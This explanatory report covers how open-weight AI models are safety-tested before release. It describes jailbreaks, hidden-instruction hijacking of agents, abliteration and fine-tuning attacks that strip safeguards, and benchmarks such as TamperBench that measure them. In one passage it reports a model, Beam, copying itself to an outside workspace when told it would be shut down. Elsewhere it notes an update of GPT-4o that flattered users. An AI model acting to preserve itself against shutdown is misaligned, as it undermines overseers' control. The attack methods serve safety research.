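# Testing open-weight AI models before release, when flaws cannot be patched afterwards

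## Why can't a released model be patched?

Pre-release testing of open-weight AI models means searching for flaws in a model while its developer can still correct them for everyone. After release, the model is a file on other people's computers. Ordinary software is also stored on other people's computers, and its makers deal with flaws by sending out patches, which are changes that remove or block a known flaw in copies already in use. How well patching works for an AI model depends on how the developer distributes it.

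### Weights, hosting and open release

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts to improve these predictions. The program code around the weights is short and fairly generic by comparison, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power has a working copy of the model. Fine-tuning is a further, much cheaper round of training on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might use it to teach a model how to handle the hospital's paperwork.

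A hosted model's weights stay on its provider's machines, and customers use the model through a website or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, usually from Hugging Face, a website that stores and distributes such models. People often call these models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. The framework, written jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes open release as "one-directional". The owner of a hosted model can publish its weights at any time, but nobody can make them private again afterwards.

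Both kinds of model come with safeguards against harmful output. Some are built into the weights during training, when the developer rewards the model for refusing requests such as help with a cyberattack. Others are separate from the model. The most common is a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something it was trained to refuse.

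### One flaw report in two settings

A researcher might find an odd way of framing requests that gets a model to help write malicious software, and report it to the developer.

If the model is hosted, the developer's staff first reproduce the report by running the input and its variants many times against the version customers are using. They adjust the classifier to recognise the pattern, and once they switch it on, every customer's requests pass through it. They search their logs for accounts that have already used the trick and suspend them. Over the following weeks, they retrain the model on examples of the attack so that it refuses even without the classifier. They serve the new weights at the same address, so customers don't have to do anything, and many never notice. If all this fails, the provider can switch the model off. When Microsoft retires a model on its cloud service, requests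 to existing deployments return an error.

A case from June 2026 followed most of these steps, though in a messier order. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, writing code that showed how to exploit one. On June 12 the US government, which had learned of the report, placed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then reviewed the report, found that several weaker models could do the same things, and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Service resumed on July 1. It is debatable whether the bypass deserved such a response, since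 by Anthropic's account it exposed only routine defensive work. But Anthropic was able to suspend the model for all users at once and restore it with a fix within three weeks.

If the developer of an open-weight model received the imagined report, reproducing the trick it describes would be no harder than before, and any outsider could do it too. The developer can publish a classifier to run beside the model, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it, and an attacker will leave it off. Tse and colleagues still see some value in such add-ons, because they prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users. The developer also has no accounts to monitor and no log of requests, so it cannot tell whether anyone is using the trick.

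A developer can retrain a released model and publish the result as a new version, but this protects only those who adopt it. Someone who wants the flaw will keep the old file. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

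Developers have withdrawn open models, but copies have survived even when the developer acted quickly. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it elsewhere. The following year, Microsoft released a speech generator on August 25 and removed its code on September 5, after finding people using it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", according to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025). A user had saved the largest version the day before the removal, according to *vibevoice-models*, the page of a public copy. People who save copies may mean no harm. The person who reposted *Mage-Flow*, another model that Microsoft had taken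 down, did so to keep it available to researchers.

Google's model Gemma shows both settings, since Google hosted it and also released the weights. In late 2025 the US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation, with links to news stories that did not exist. Google removed the model from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers. Android Authority reported Google's explanation that it had never meant Gemma for factual questions from consumers. Senator Blackburn's office (2025), in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. The letter is a political document and makes much larger charges, but it is correct on this point. Removing Gemma from AI Studio stopped casual users from reaching it there,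 but did not change any copy that had already been downloaded.

Supporters of open weights argue that openness brings flaws to light. In July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter saying that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", while a broad community can examine open ones, find their vulnerabilities and build safeguards (quoted at length in Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that he agreed with much of the letter but did not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. (Anthropic sells hosted models and has a commercial interest here, as do many of the signatories on the other side.) The letter is right that openness helps people find flaws. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 post by Thinking Machines, which itself releases open-weight models, credits open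 weights with much of what researchers know about how shallow refusals are. But patching a flaw also requires getting the repair into the copies people are running, and a larger community of researchers does not give anyone the power to do that.

### What counts as a vulnerability

In conventional software, engineers can usually trace a vulnerability to specific lines of code. If a programmer forgot to check the length of an input, for example, an engineer can correct that line and test that the fault is gone.

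A model has no such line. Its refusals are tendencies that it picked up from examples, and they depend on a great many weights at once. Rewording a request can defeat them. So can asking again, because most systems choose each word partly at random and the same input may fail on Monday and work on Tuesday. A vulnerability in a model is therefore a matter of rates: how often does this kind of input get that kind of output? The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, puts the success of sophisticated attackers at around half when they have ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be just under 7%, since 0.93 multiplied by itself ten times is about one half. A model like that would look fairly safe to anyone who tried it once. (Real attackers learn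 from their failures, so the attempts are not really independent.)

A repair can also be partial. Anthropic reported the success of its new classifier as a percentage, and thinks it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. A developer can make jailbreaks rarer, narrower and harder to carry out. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic has proposed grading each jailbreak on four counts: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily others can get hold of the technique. The last can change overnight if somebody posts online a technique that only a specialist could have found on release day. A company that hosts its model can respond by strengthening its defences, but the publisher of an open-weight model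 cannot, however serious the flaw becomes.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its refusals by fine-tuning the weights or editing them directly. This is called a tampering attack, and it doesn't require clever inputs. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make tampering burdensome.

### Two kinds of victim

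It matters a good deal who gets hurt, because testing helps some victims far more than others.

The first case is a member of the public harmed by someone who downloads a model, removes its refusals and uses it for scams or malicious software. This attacker doesn't need the jailbreak in the imagined report, and may not need any skill either. Tse and colleagues observe that one capable team can remove the safeguards and re-release the model for ordinary users to run. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited so that they no longer refuse, on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, put the number of models tuned to lack safeguards at roughly 7,000, and said that people who make sexual images of children favour open models because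 they run offline, where there is little chance of moderation. These counts don't show how many people use the models, or for what. Still, few released models seem to be beyond attackers' reach. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

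Repairing a jailbreak before release does very little to protect people from someone who removes the model's safeguards. Testing can measure the more important things, which are how much harm the model could help with once its safeguards are gone and how much of that is new compared with what people can already download. If the results are bad, the developer's remedies are drastic. It can train the model differently so that it never acquires the dangerous knowledge, restrict access, or withhold the weights.

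The other victim is an honest business that runs the model unaltered. Such a business may have good reasons to avoid a hosted service. When Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its own systems in 2026, it first tried hosted models, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house.

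An operator like this doesn't want to remove the safeguards, but attackers can still reach the model through its inputs. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, defines agent hijacking as hiding instructions in an email, website or code repository that an AI agent will read, to make it send out private data or run malicious code. Some models resist this better than others. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried hijacked GLM-5.2, and the model resisted the centre's own red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as closed American ones. In tests of eight open-weight models, Cisco found that attacks spread over several turns succeeded two to ten times as often as single messages.

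Work before release helps directly here, because every copy includes the resistance to hijacking that the developer trains into the weights, and the business has every reason to keep it. Some repair is also possible after release, since the business can run the optional filter and install the new version. These protections still have gaps. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, so a company may make its own copy less safe without knowing it. A flaw in a popular model also recurs in every product built on it, and some operators are careless. The security firms SentinelOne and Censys studied thousands of self-run open models over 293 days. Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports their warning that criminals could take over the computers running these models to send spam or spread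 disinformation, which would harm the careless operators as well as the recipients.

### The question for testing before release

The provider of a hosted model sees each new attack in its logs and fixes the flaw. The developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate attacks before release, or else make sure that the results are tolerable even when they succeed. Makers of chips with startup code built permanently into the silicon have faced a similar problem for years. Whether work before release can make up for the lack of repair afterwards may well depend on which of the two victims is considered, since the business needs a model that resists attack and the public needs a sound decision about whether to release it at all.

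Developers test a model in several ways before release. Their own staff red-team it, by hand and with automated attacks, and retrain it on what they find. White-box testing gives testers the weights and internal states that any downloader will have, so they can try tampering with the model as well as asking it trick questions. Some developers also use malicious fine-tuning, which means training a copy to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst case. Outside specialists independently repeat some of these tests, and public contests offer prizes for flaws that other testers missed. In a staged release, the developer first runs the model as a hosted service and publishes the weights only after seeing how people use and attack it.

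## How do developers find and fix flaws before release?

Much of the work inside a company is a repeated cycle in which testers attack the model, their colleagues turn the successful attacks into training examples, and the testers then attack the retrained model. Microsoft called this a "break-fix" cycle when it prepared Phi-3, a family of small open-weight models it released in April 2024.

Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how a red team, independent of the staff who trained the models, played two kinds of user. The low-skilled user asked directly for harmful content. The intermediate user disguised requests with simple codes, tried public jailbreaks, or escalated gradually from innocent questions. A program called PyRIT automated much of this, and the testers checked its scoring by hand. Successful attacks shaped the next round of training data. After several rounds,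 the models produced 75% less harmful content, on average, in response to the red team's prompts. This figure may overstate the improvement, because the same team's findings had guided the training, so it is best read as progress against attacks that Microsoft already knew about.

### The cycle step by step

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a loop in more detail. Beam is an open-weight model built mainly for coding and agentic work. Reflection AI released the weights on October 16, 2026 (Marshall, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, 2026), and the technical report followed in November.

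The developer has to decide what counts as a failure before anyone attacks the model. Reflection's main test covers 15 categories of harm, from fraud to biological weapons, and sorts requests into four grades: clearly harmless, sensitive but permissible, harmful behind an innocent-looking frame, and clearly harmful. The model should answer requests in the first two grades, and refusing them counts as a failure. It should refuse requests in the last two or steer towards something safer.

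These definitions determine much of what testers find. According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), the kind of harm named in testers' instructions changes the results about as much as the choice of model does. A red team may therefore report few failures in an area because the model is sound there, or because the testers weren't told to look there.

Developers then test the model by attacking it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends automated attacks for breadth and human attackers for depth, and Reflection used both. It ran 1,000 hours of red-teaming with the contractor Handshake and 500 with the contractor Mercor. Its own staff made more than 2,000 attempts over 96 hours, working from a list of 19 families of attack. The security firm Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker called Shade, which makes up to 200 attempts at each harmful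 goal.

This testing produces more transcripts than people can read, so another language model usually sorts them first. Reflection compared its automated judge with human readers on 600 responses, and the two agreed 91.5% of the time. The human readers often disagreed with each other about whether a reply was a refusal or a polite change of subject, which is one reason Reflection scores both as safe. Reflection's safety team also read the automated attackers' successes to confirm that they broke the company's policy.

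Developers then write training data, because a successful attack provides only an example of a bad answer, and the model also needs good ones to learn from. Reflection gave a model the written safety policy along with each request, had it draft several answers, and threw out any that helped with harm or refused a harmless request. A second model rewrote the remaining drafts so that their reasoning no longer repeated the policy. Reflection then trained its model on the requests and answers without the policy, so the model had to learn to apply the principles by itself. Some examples start in the middle of a conversation that has already gone wrong, to teach the model to recover.

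Reflection did this retraining on a separate copy of the model. It first trained the copy to imitate the good answers, then trained it on new tasks, rewarding it for helping with harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. Reflection dropped tasks the copy already handled reliably. Finally, it trained Beam to combine this copy's behaviour with that of another copy trained for coding and reasoning.

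Developers retest the model on earlier failures, new attacks and harmless requests that look suspicious. An open-weight developer also has to check compressed versions of the model, because many users run them to save memory. Reflection found that compression made little difference to how often Beam refused harmful requests. The full-precision model refused 88.9% of them, and two compressed versions refused 88.5% and 89.7%.

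Researchers are now automating more of the loop. In *ReSI* (2026), several attack programs try requests from a pool on the current model, and the requests that draw unsafe responses are used in the next round of training. *Safin-1.5* (2026) applies the same method and uses small pilot runs to choose which attacks and training techniques to try at full scale. Extra rounds should therefore take fewer resources. People will need to add new attacks and kinds of request to the pools, because the loop can only repair failures that the attack programs find.

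### What retraining fixes and what it moves

Retraining is good at making familiar attacks fail more often, but it can leave slower attacks working. When Microsoft's red team tested the later Phi-3.5-MoE in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, the model typically refused direct requests and withstood common jailbreaks in all four languages. Testers who drew it into role-play over several turns still got sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language.

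Fixes can also make a model refuse too much. Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models with XSTest, a set of 200 requests that most models should refuse and 250 safe ones, many of which resemble the unsafe ones. Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the unsafe requests and 26.4% of the safe ones, while Phi-3-medium refused 79% and 12.4%. Some of these needless refusals were avoidable, because a version of Meta's Llama 3 refused slightly more of the unsafe requests than Phi-3-medium did but only 2.4% of the safe ones.

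Reflection saw the same trade-off during training. While the safety copy was being trained with rewards, its refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and its answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%, both in relative terms. Combining it with the other copy then lowered refusals of harmful requests by 4.4% and raised answers to harmless ones by 9.9%. In an earlier experiment, Reflection used the same training data with a safety copy five times as large. Needless refusals fell by almost half, while performance on harmful requests fell by about 3%, so a more capable model seems to be better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

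The released Beam answers 81.5% of the harmless requests in Reflection's test. Nearly all of these requests concern sensitive subjects, so its refusal rate is higher there than in ordinary use. On 100,000 ordinary chatbot prompts, it refused only 2.3%. The refusals mainly affect people whose legitimate requests resemble ones the model should refuse. Beam complied with just 70.8% of the requests that Reflection considered sensitive but permissible. Hugging Face staff had a similar problem with hosted models, which were unwilling to help them investigate a break-in.

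A low failure rate per attempt can also hide a model's weakness against a patient attacker. Shade's individual attempts on Beam rarely succeeded, but a persistent search could still find a working attack in most scenarios involving cyberattacks, influence operations, general harmful content and hidden instructions aimed at agents. For biological and chemical weapons, attacks succeeded in fewer than half of the scenarios. The provider of a hosted model might at least notice an account making 200 attempts.

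### Inkling: broad testing, little detail on repairs

Thinking Machines, led by Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. It has disclosed more about how it tested the model than about what it fixed. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026), a document describing the model's properties and tests, states that the company "applied mitigations to reduce risks before release", but gives neither the number of rounds nor before-and-after figures. Willison remarked in *Inkling* (2026) that the card was much shorter than American labs' cards usually are.

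Thinking Machines' internal tests of Inkling had three tracks. The first covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, and tested what the model knew and whether it could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered misuse more broadly, including tasks where the model used tools as an agent. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages and presented them as text, images and audio, because safety training on written requests might not carry over to spoken ones. In each track, Thinking Machines found Inkling comparable to other open-weight models, but it did not publish the scores.

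Thinking Machines gave four outside organisations early access to its model. Scale AI looked for violations of the company's rules for the model. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to get the model to give dangerous help with weapons and cyberattacks, while Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could detect when it was being tested. Thinking Machines reported that the testers found no capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow and, where relevant, no safeguards meaningfully weaker than those of existing models.

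Thinking Machines also fine-tuned copies of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and ran them through the tests on weapons and cyberattacks. The copies did no better than existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk, and reached the same conclusion about a smaller version, Inkling-Small.

The published safety scores come from two benchmarks. The first, FORTRESS, has adversarial requests on dangerous subjects and harmless requests on similar subjects. Inkling scored 78.0% on the adversarial requests, the best of the six open-weight models in the card, and 95.9% on the harmless ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.0% on the adversarial requests. Among hosted models, Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0% on the adversarial requests but only 55.1% on the harmless ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Inkling on both. The second benchmark, StrongREJECT,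 uses known jailbreaks. Inkling scored 98.6%, but every model in the comparison, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored at least 98%, so the result is of little use to a prospective user.

Inkling's card has no score for resistance to hidden instructions. Reflection AI later tested this on two sets of office-like tasks, in which material the agent had to read contained a planted message that posed as the user. Inkling carried out the attacker's instruction in 43.4% of attempts on one set and 45.4% on the other, the worst result among eleven models. Beam's rates were 3.1% and 3.6%. Reflection is a competitor, used its own software to run every model, and tried only one fixed form of attack, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution. Still, the gap is very large, and a company choosing a model for its email system could not have learned of it from Inkling's benchmark scores.

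Thinking Machines admits one weakness, an "occasional tendency to comply with role-play and indirectly framed prompts" on harmful topics. It considers this normal for an open-weight model and advises developers to add a filter such as Llama Guard. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), dated two weeks later, repeats the admission and the advice almost word for word. The smaller model scored 71.6% on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, lower than the larger model.

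### How gpt-oss compared with a hosted model

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models allow a more direct comparison between open and hosted models, because OpenAI trained both kinds with similar methods. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares them with o4-mini, a hosted model of the time. These results are for the models as released, and OpenAI studied maliciously fine-tuned copies separately.

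The open models handled plain requests for forbidden content well. On OpenAI's standard test, they generally came within one or two points of o4-mini. On a harder set of longer, more realistic conversations, they beat it in most categories, though both did worse on requests about violent crime. They resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini. They did worse than it when a user tried to override the system message, the operator's standing instructions placed before every conversation.

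| Share of tests passed | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini (hosted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unsafe answers about violent crime (harder set) | 81.7% | 74.4% | 84.5% |
| Resisting known jailbreaks (violence) | 98.3% | 97.9% | 99.1% |
| Keeping the system message secret | 83.2% | 88.1% | 99.3% |
| Following the system message when a user tries to override it | 78.0% | 63.9% | 91.7% |

OpenAI did not know why the models were weaker here, but it warned that adding a warning to the system message to block a new jailbreak may work less well on gpt-oss than on o4-mini. This is a drawback for an open-weight model because the system message is one of the few things an operator can change without new weights. OpenAI pointed out that developers can fine-tune the models against the jailbreaks they encounter, but this leaves each operator to make the repair.

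The open models also invented more facts. In a test on public information about people, gpt-oss-120b answered wrongly 49.1% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 53.2%, compared with 36.1% for o4-mini. OpenAI had expected this, because smaller models know less about the world, and suggested letting the models look things up. It deliberately left another weakness in place by not training the models' written reasoning to look acceptable, because it feared this would teach them to hide misbehaviour. It warned developers to filter that reasoning before showing it to users.

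### Why release a model with known weaknesses?

Developers don't expect to eliminate every failure, so they have to decide which ones to accept. Reflection knew that Shade could find a successful attack in most scenarios outside biology and chemistry. It also knew that in a staged test, Beam learned it would be shut down before finishing its job and began copying itself to an outside workspace so the copy could finish. Beam usually noted in its reasoning that this was not allowed. Reflection still released the model because it judged that the release did not materially worsen the threat compared with similar open-weight models.

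Microsoft gave much the same reason for releasing Phi-3, as did Thinking Machines for Inkling. On this view, developers should judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already get. The argument is reasonable for a single release. An attacker who already has a stronger model gains little from a weaker one, and another month spent on Inkling's role-play problem would not have stopped anyone from removing its refusals altogether. But the baseline rises with each release. If every developer compares its model with its rivals' latest models, many small increases in risk could add up to a level that none of them would have accepted in a single step. Thinking Machines accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

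Marginal risk is also a poor guide for an honest business, which cares whether this model will leak its files, even if many others would too. To protect such a business, developers rely on safeguards that the operator adds, and there is some evidence that these work. Reflection AI repeated its hidden-instruction tests with a short standing instruction to treat anything the agent reads as data, not commands. Inkling's failure rates fell from 43.4% and 45.4% to 1.1% and 4.6%, with no loss in ordinary performance. The rates for gpt-oss-120b fell from 32.5% and 38.6% to 5.2% and 11.6%, the highest remaining among the eleven models. This fits OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss is less reliable at putting an operator's instructions first. Reflection AI did not adapt the attack to the new instruction, as a real attacker might, and the safeguard helps only operators who know to add it.

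## What does testing with full access to the weights reveal?

In most of the tests described so far, testers sent a model requests and read its answers. In white-box testing, they can also inspect the weights and the numbers the model computes as it runs, and change either, as can anyone who downloads the model.

### Why prompting gives only a lower bound

The worst behaviour that testers find is a lower bound on the worst a model can do, because they can try only a sample of the possible inputs. If a red team sends a model 10,000 harmful requests and 50 succeed, the team knows that the model is at least that weak, but a request it didn't try might have done worse. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible inputs of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) than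 particles in the known universe.

A refusal is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the knowledge to answer or may have been trained not to share it. Reliable refusals might be enough for a hosted model, but the difference is crucial for an open-weight model. Someone who downloads it can remove the refusal behavior fairly easily but would have to supply any missing knowledge.

Che and colleagues borrow their remedy from structural engineers, who design buildings to bear several times the expected load. Testers can likewise put a model under more strain than any user could by typing requests.

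### What the testers change

The least invasive attacks change only the input. A tester who has the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the chance of a forbidden answer. The results, called gradients, guide the tester towards a more effective prompt, which someone who sees only the model's replies has to find by trial and error.

In other attacks, testers leave the weights unchanged and alter the activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes and generates text. This can put the model into a state that none of their prompts reached.

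Fine-tuning attacks change the weights through further training. Testers may update every weight or use LoRA, which trains a small add-on and takes less compute. They train on harmful examples to imitate someone who downloads the model to misuse it, and on harmless examples to imitate a business that accidentally damages the safeguards while adapting the model.

Testers can also edit the weights directly, without training. Pruning deletes weights that seem to matter little. Abliteration removes a pattern that the model uses to refuse requests, and it is the technique behind the thousands of models on Hugging Face that never refuse.

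Whatever they change, testers are looking for the most damaging result that an attacker could afford:

*maximise H(a(M)) over every change a that costs at most B, while U(a(M)) ≥ (1 − ε) × U(M)*

Here *M* is the original model and *a(M)* is the model after the change *a*. *H* scores how much harmful help a model gives, and *U* scores its general usefulness. *B* is the attacker's budget, which testers may measure in training steps, examples, computing time, money or attempts. *ε* is the share of the model's usefulness that the attacker is willing to lose.

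The condition on usefulness excludes attacks that leave a model that may agree to any request but can't give much useful help. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the most harmful result without this condition, and one attack cut Qwen3-8B's score on a test of general knowledge from 59% to 18%.

Testers with a limited budget cannot try every change to the weights, so their results are still only a lower bound on what the model can be made to do. This bound is usually much higher than the one found by prompting.

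### Can tampering warn of unknown prompts?

Che and colleagues wanted to know whether tampering could also reveal weaknesses to prompts that nobody has thought of yet. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model lose its knowledge of a subject, in this case biology with possible uses in weapons. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65 models.

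The researchers attacked every model with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. After each attack, the model answered multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Bio, a public test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Random guessing would score about 25%. The table shows the original model and the best version from four of the eight methods.

| Model | WMDP-Bio score before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation quality (out of 10) |
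|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that RR had almost erased the knowledge, but tampering restored nearly all of it. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. TAR resisted tampering best, but the resulting model could barely hold a conversation.

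On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. Che and colleagues then tried a prompt attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models. A developer who fine-tunes a model and recovers little knowledge therefore has decent evidence, though not proof, that unfamiliar prompts won't recover much more.

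All 65 models were derived from one small model, and larger models may behave differently. Che and colleagues ran a parallel test on nine models trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompting, but nine models were too few to show whether those vulnerable to tampering were also the most vulnerable to jailbreaks.

### Safeguards that seemed to last

TAR's developers designed it to survive fine-tuning. It simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and adjusts the weights so that these attacks make little progress. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented TAR as the first method to withstand the red-teaming its developers considered, which included 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps. An earlier method, RepNoise, scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful material. Its developers reported that a protected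 model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after an attacker trained it on up to 10,000 examples.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the published models. For RepNoise, they used the original code and settings and changed only the order of the training examples, shuffling them so that each run of the attack went slightly differently. At two of the training speeds they tried, the worst of five runs left the protected model about as harmful as one with no protection.

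Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack passed 60%, close to the score before unlearning. The original figures were genuine and fell within the range of the repeats, but an attacker can run the same attack five times and keep the best result.

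Other small changes also affected the results. The attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the custom training code with a widely used program. An early TAR model scored at chance on WMDP-Bio in the test's standard format, but above 45% when they put the same questions in the model's normal chat format, without any tampering. A later version fixed this, but it often gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" and scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model.

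Qi and colleagues suggest that developers learn from the makers of safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know that the rating doesn't cover longer attacks or other tools. Many papers on AI safeguards have made broader claims than this with less evidence. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers often report that their own defences resist training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other teams test them, the best defences last only several hundred training steps.

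A defence that resists one kind of attack may still fail against another. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested TAR and a similar defence against simpler attacks that involve no training, and success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights, because manipulating its prompts or activations is easier.

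### TamperBench

One remedy is to have someone other than the defence's developers choose the attacks. Hossain and colleagues created TamperBench, a shared set of attacks, defences and scoring rules. They used it to test 21 models, and the University of Waterloo announced that all of them had failed. The models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and belong to the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Other researchers had hardened five of them, all versions of a single Llama model.

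The nine attacks are two kinds of harmless fine-tuning, six kinds of harmful fine-tuning and one attack on the activations. For each pairing of model and attack, a program tried 40 combinations of settings. Hossain and colleagues kept the most harmful result among those that lowered the model's general-knowledge score by no more than a tenth. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, used here to score each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether it complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is.

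Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among the unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The most effective attack, which trains the model to comply with a certain style of jailbreak, averaged 0.84 across the 21 models. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.81 or 0.82, so the high scores don't depend on one technique. Harmless fine-tuning also made models more likely to help with harmful requests, but by a smaller amount.

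The few larger models that Hossain and colleagues tested were no better protected than smaller ones. Under one harmful fine-tuning attack, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the related 8-billion-parameter model.

The study also shows how much a result can depend on the attacker's budget. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster to resist a weak attack, limited to 64 training steps and with only 2% of the examples harmful. Booster cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but under the full-strength attack every defended model in the same experiment scored at least 0.82. A developer who ran only the weak attack could have truthfully reported that the defence worked very well. A claim that a safeguard is durable therefore holds only for the attacks and budgets tested, and is hard to interpret unless the developer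 states them.

Few developers have published results from such tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public evidence that developers of open-weight models were thoroughly testing what their models could do with the safeguards removed. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests conducted before release. Thinking Machines has since reported such tests for Inkling, but without the scores.

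### Leaving the knowledge out

The defences in TamperBench's experiments are meant to make a model refuse harmful requests even if it has learned enough to answer them. A developer can also try to keep the model from learning dangerous material by removing that material from the pretraining data, the huge collection of text that gives a model most of its knowledge.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and some on text filtered to remove biology related to weapons. Their filter flags documents that contain at least two terms from a list of suspicious ones. The stricter version drops every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training phase. The more selective version uses a small classifier to decide which flagged documents to drop. Filtering took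 less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

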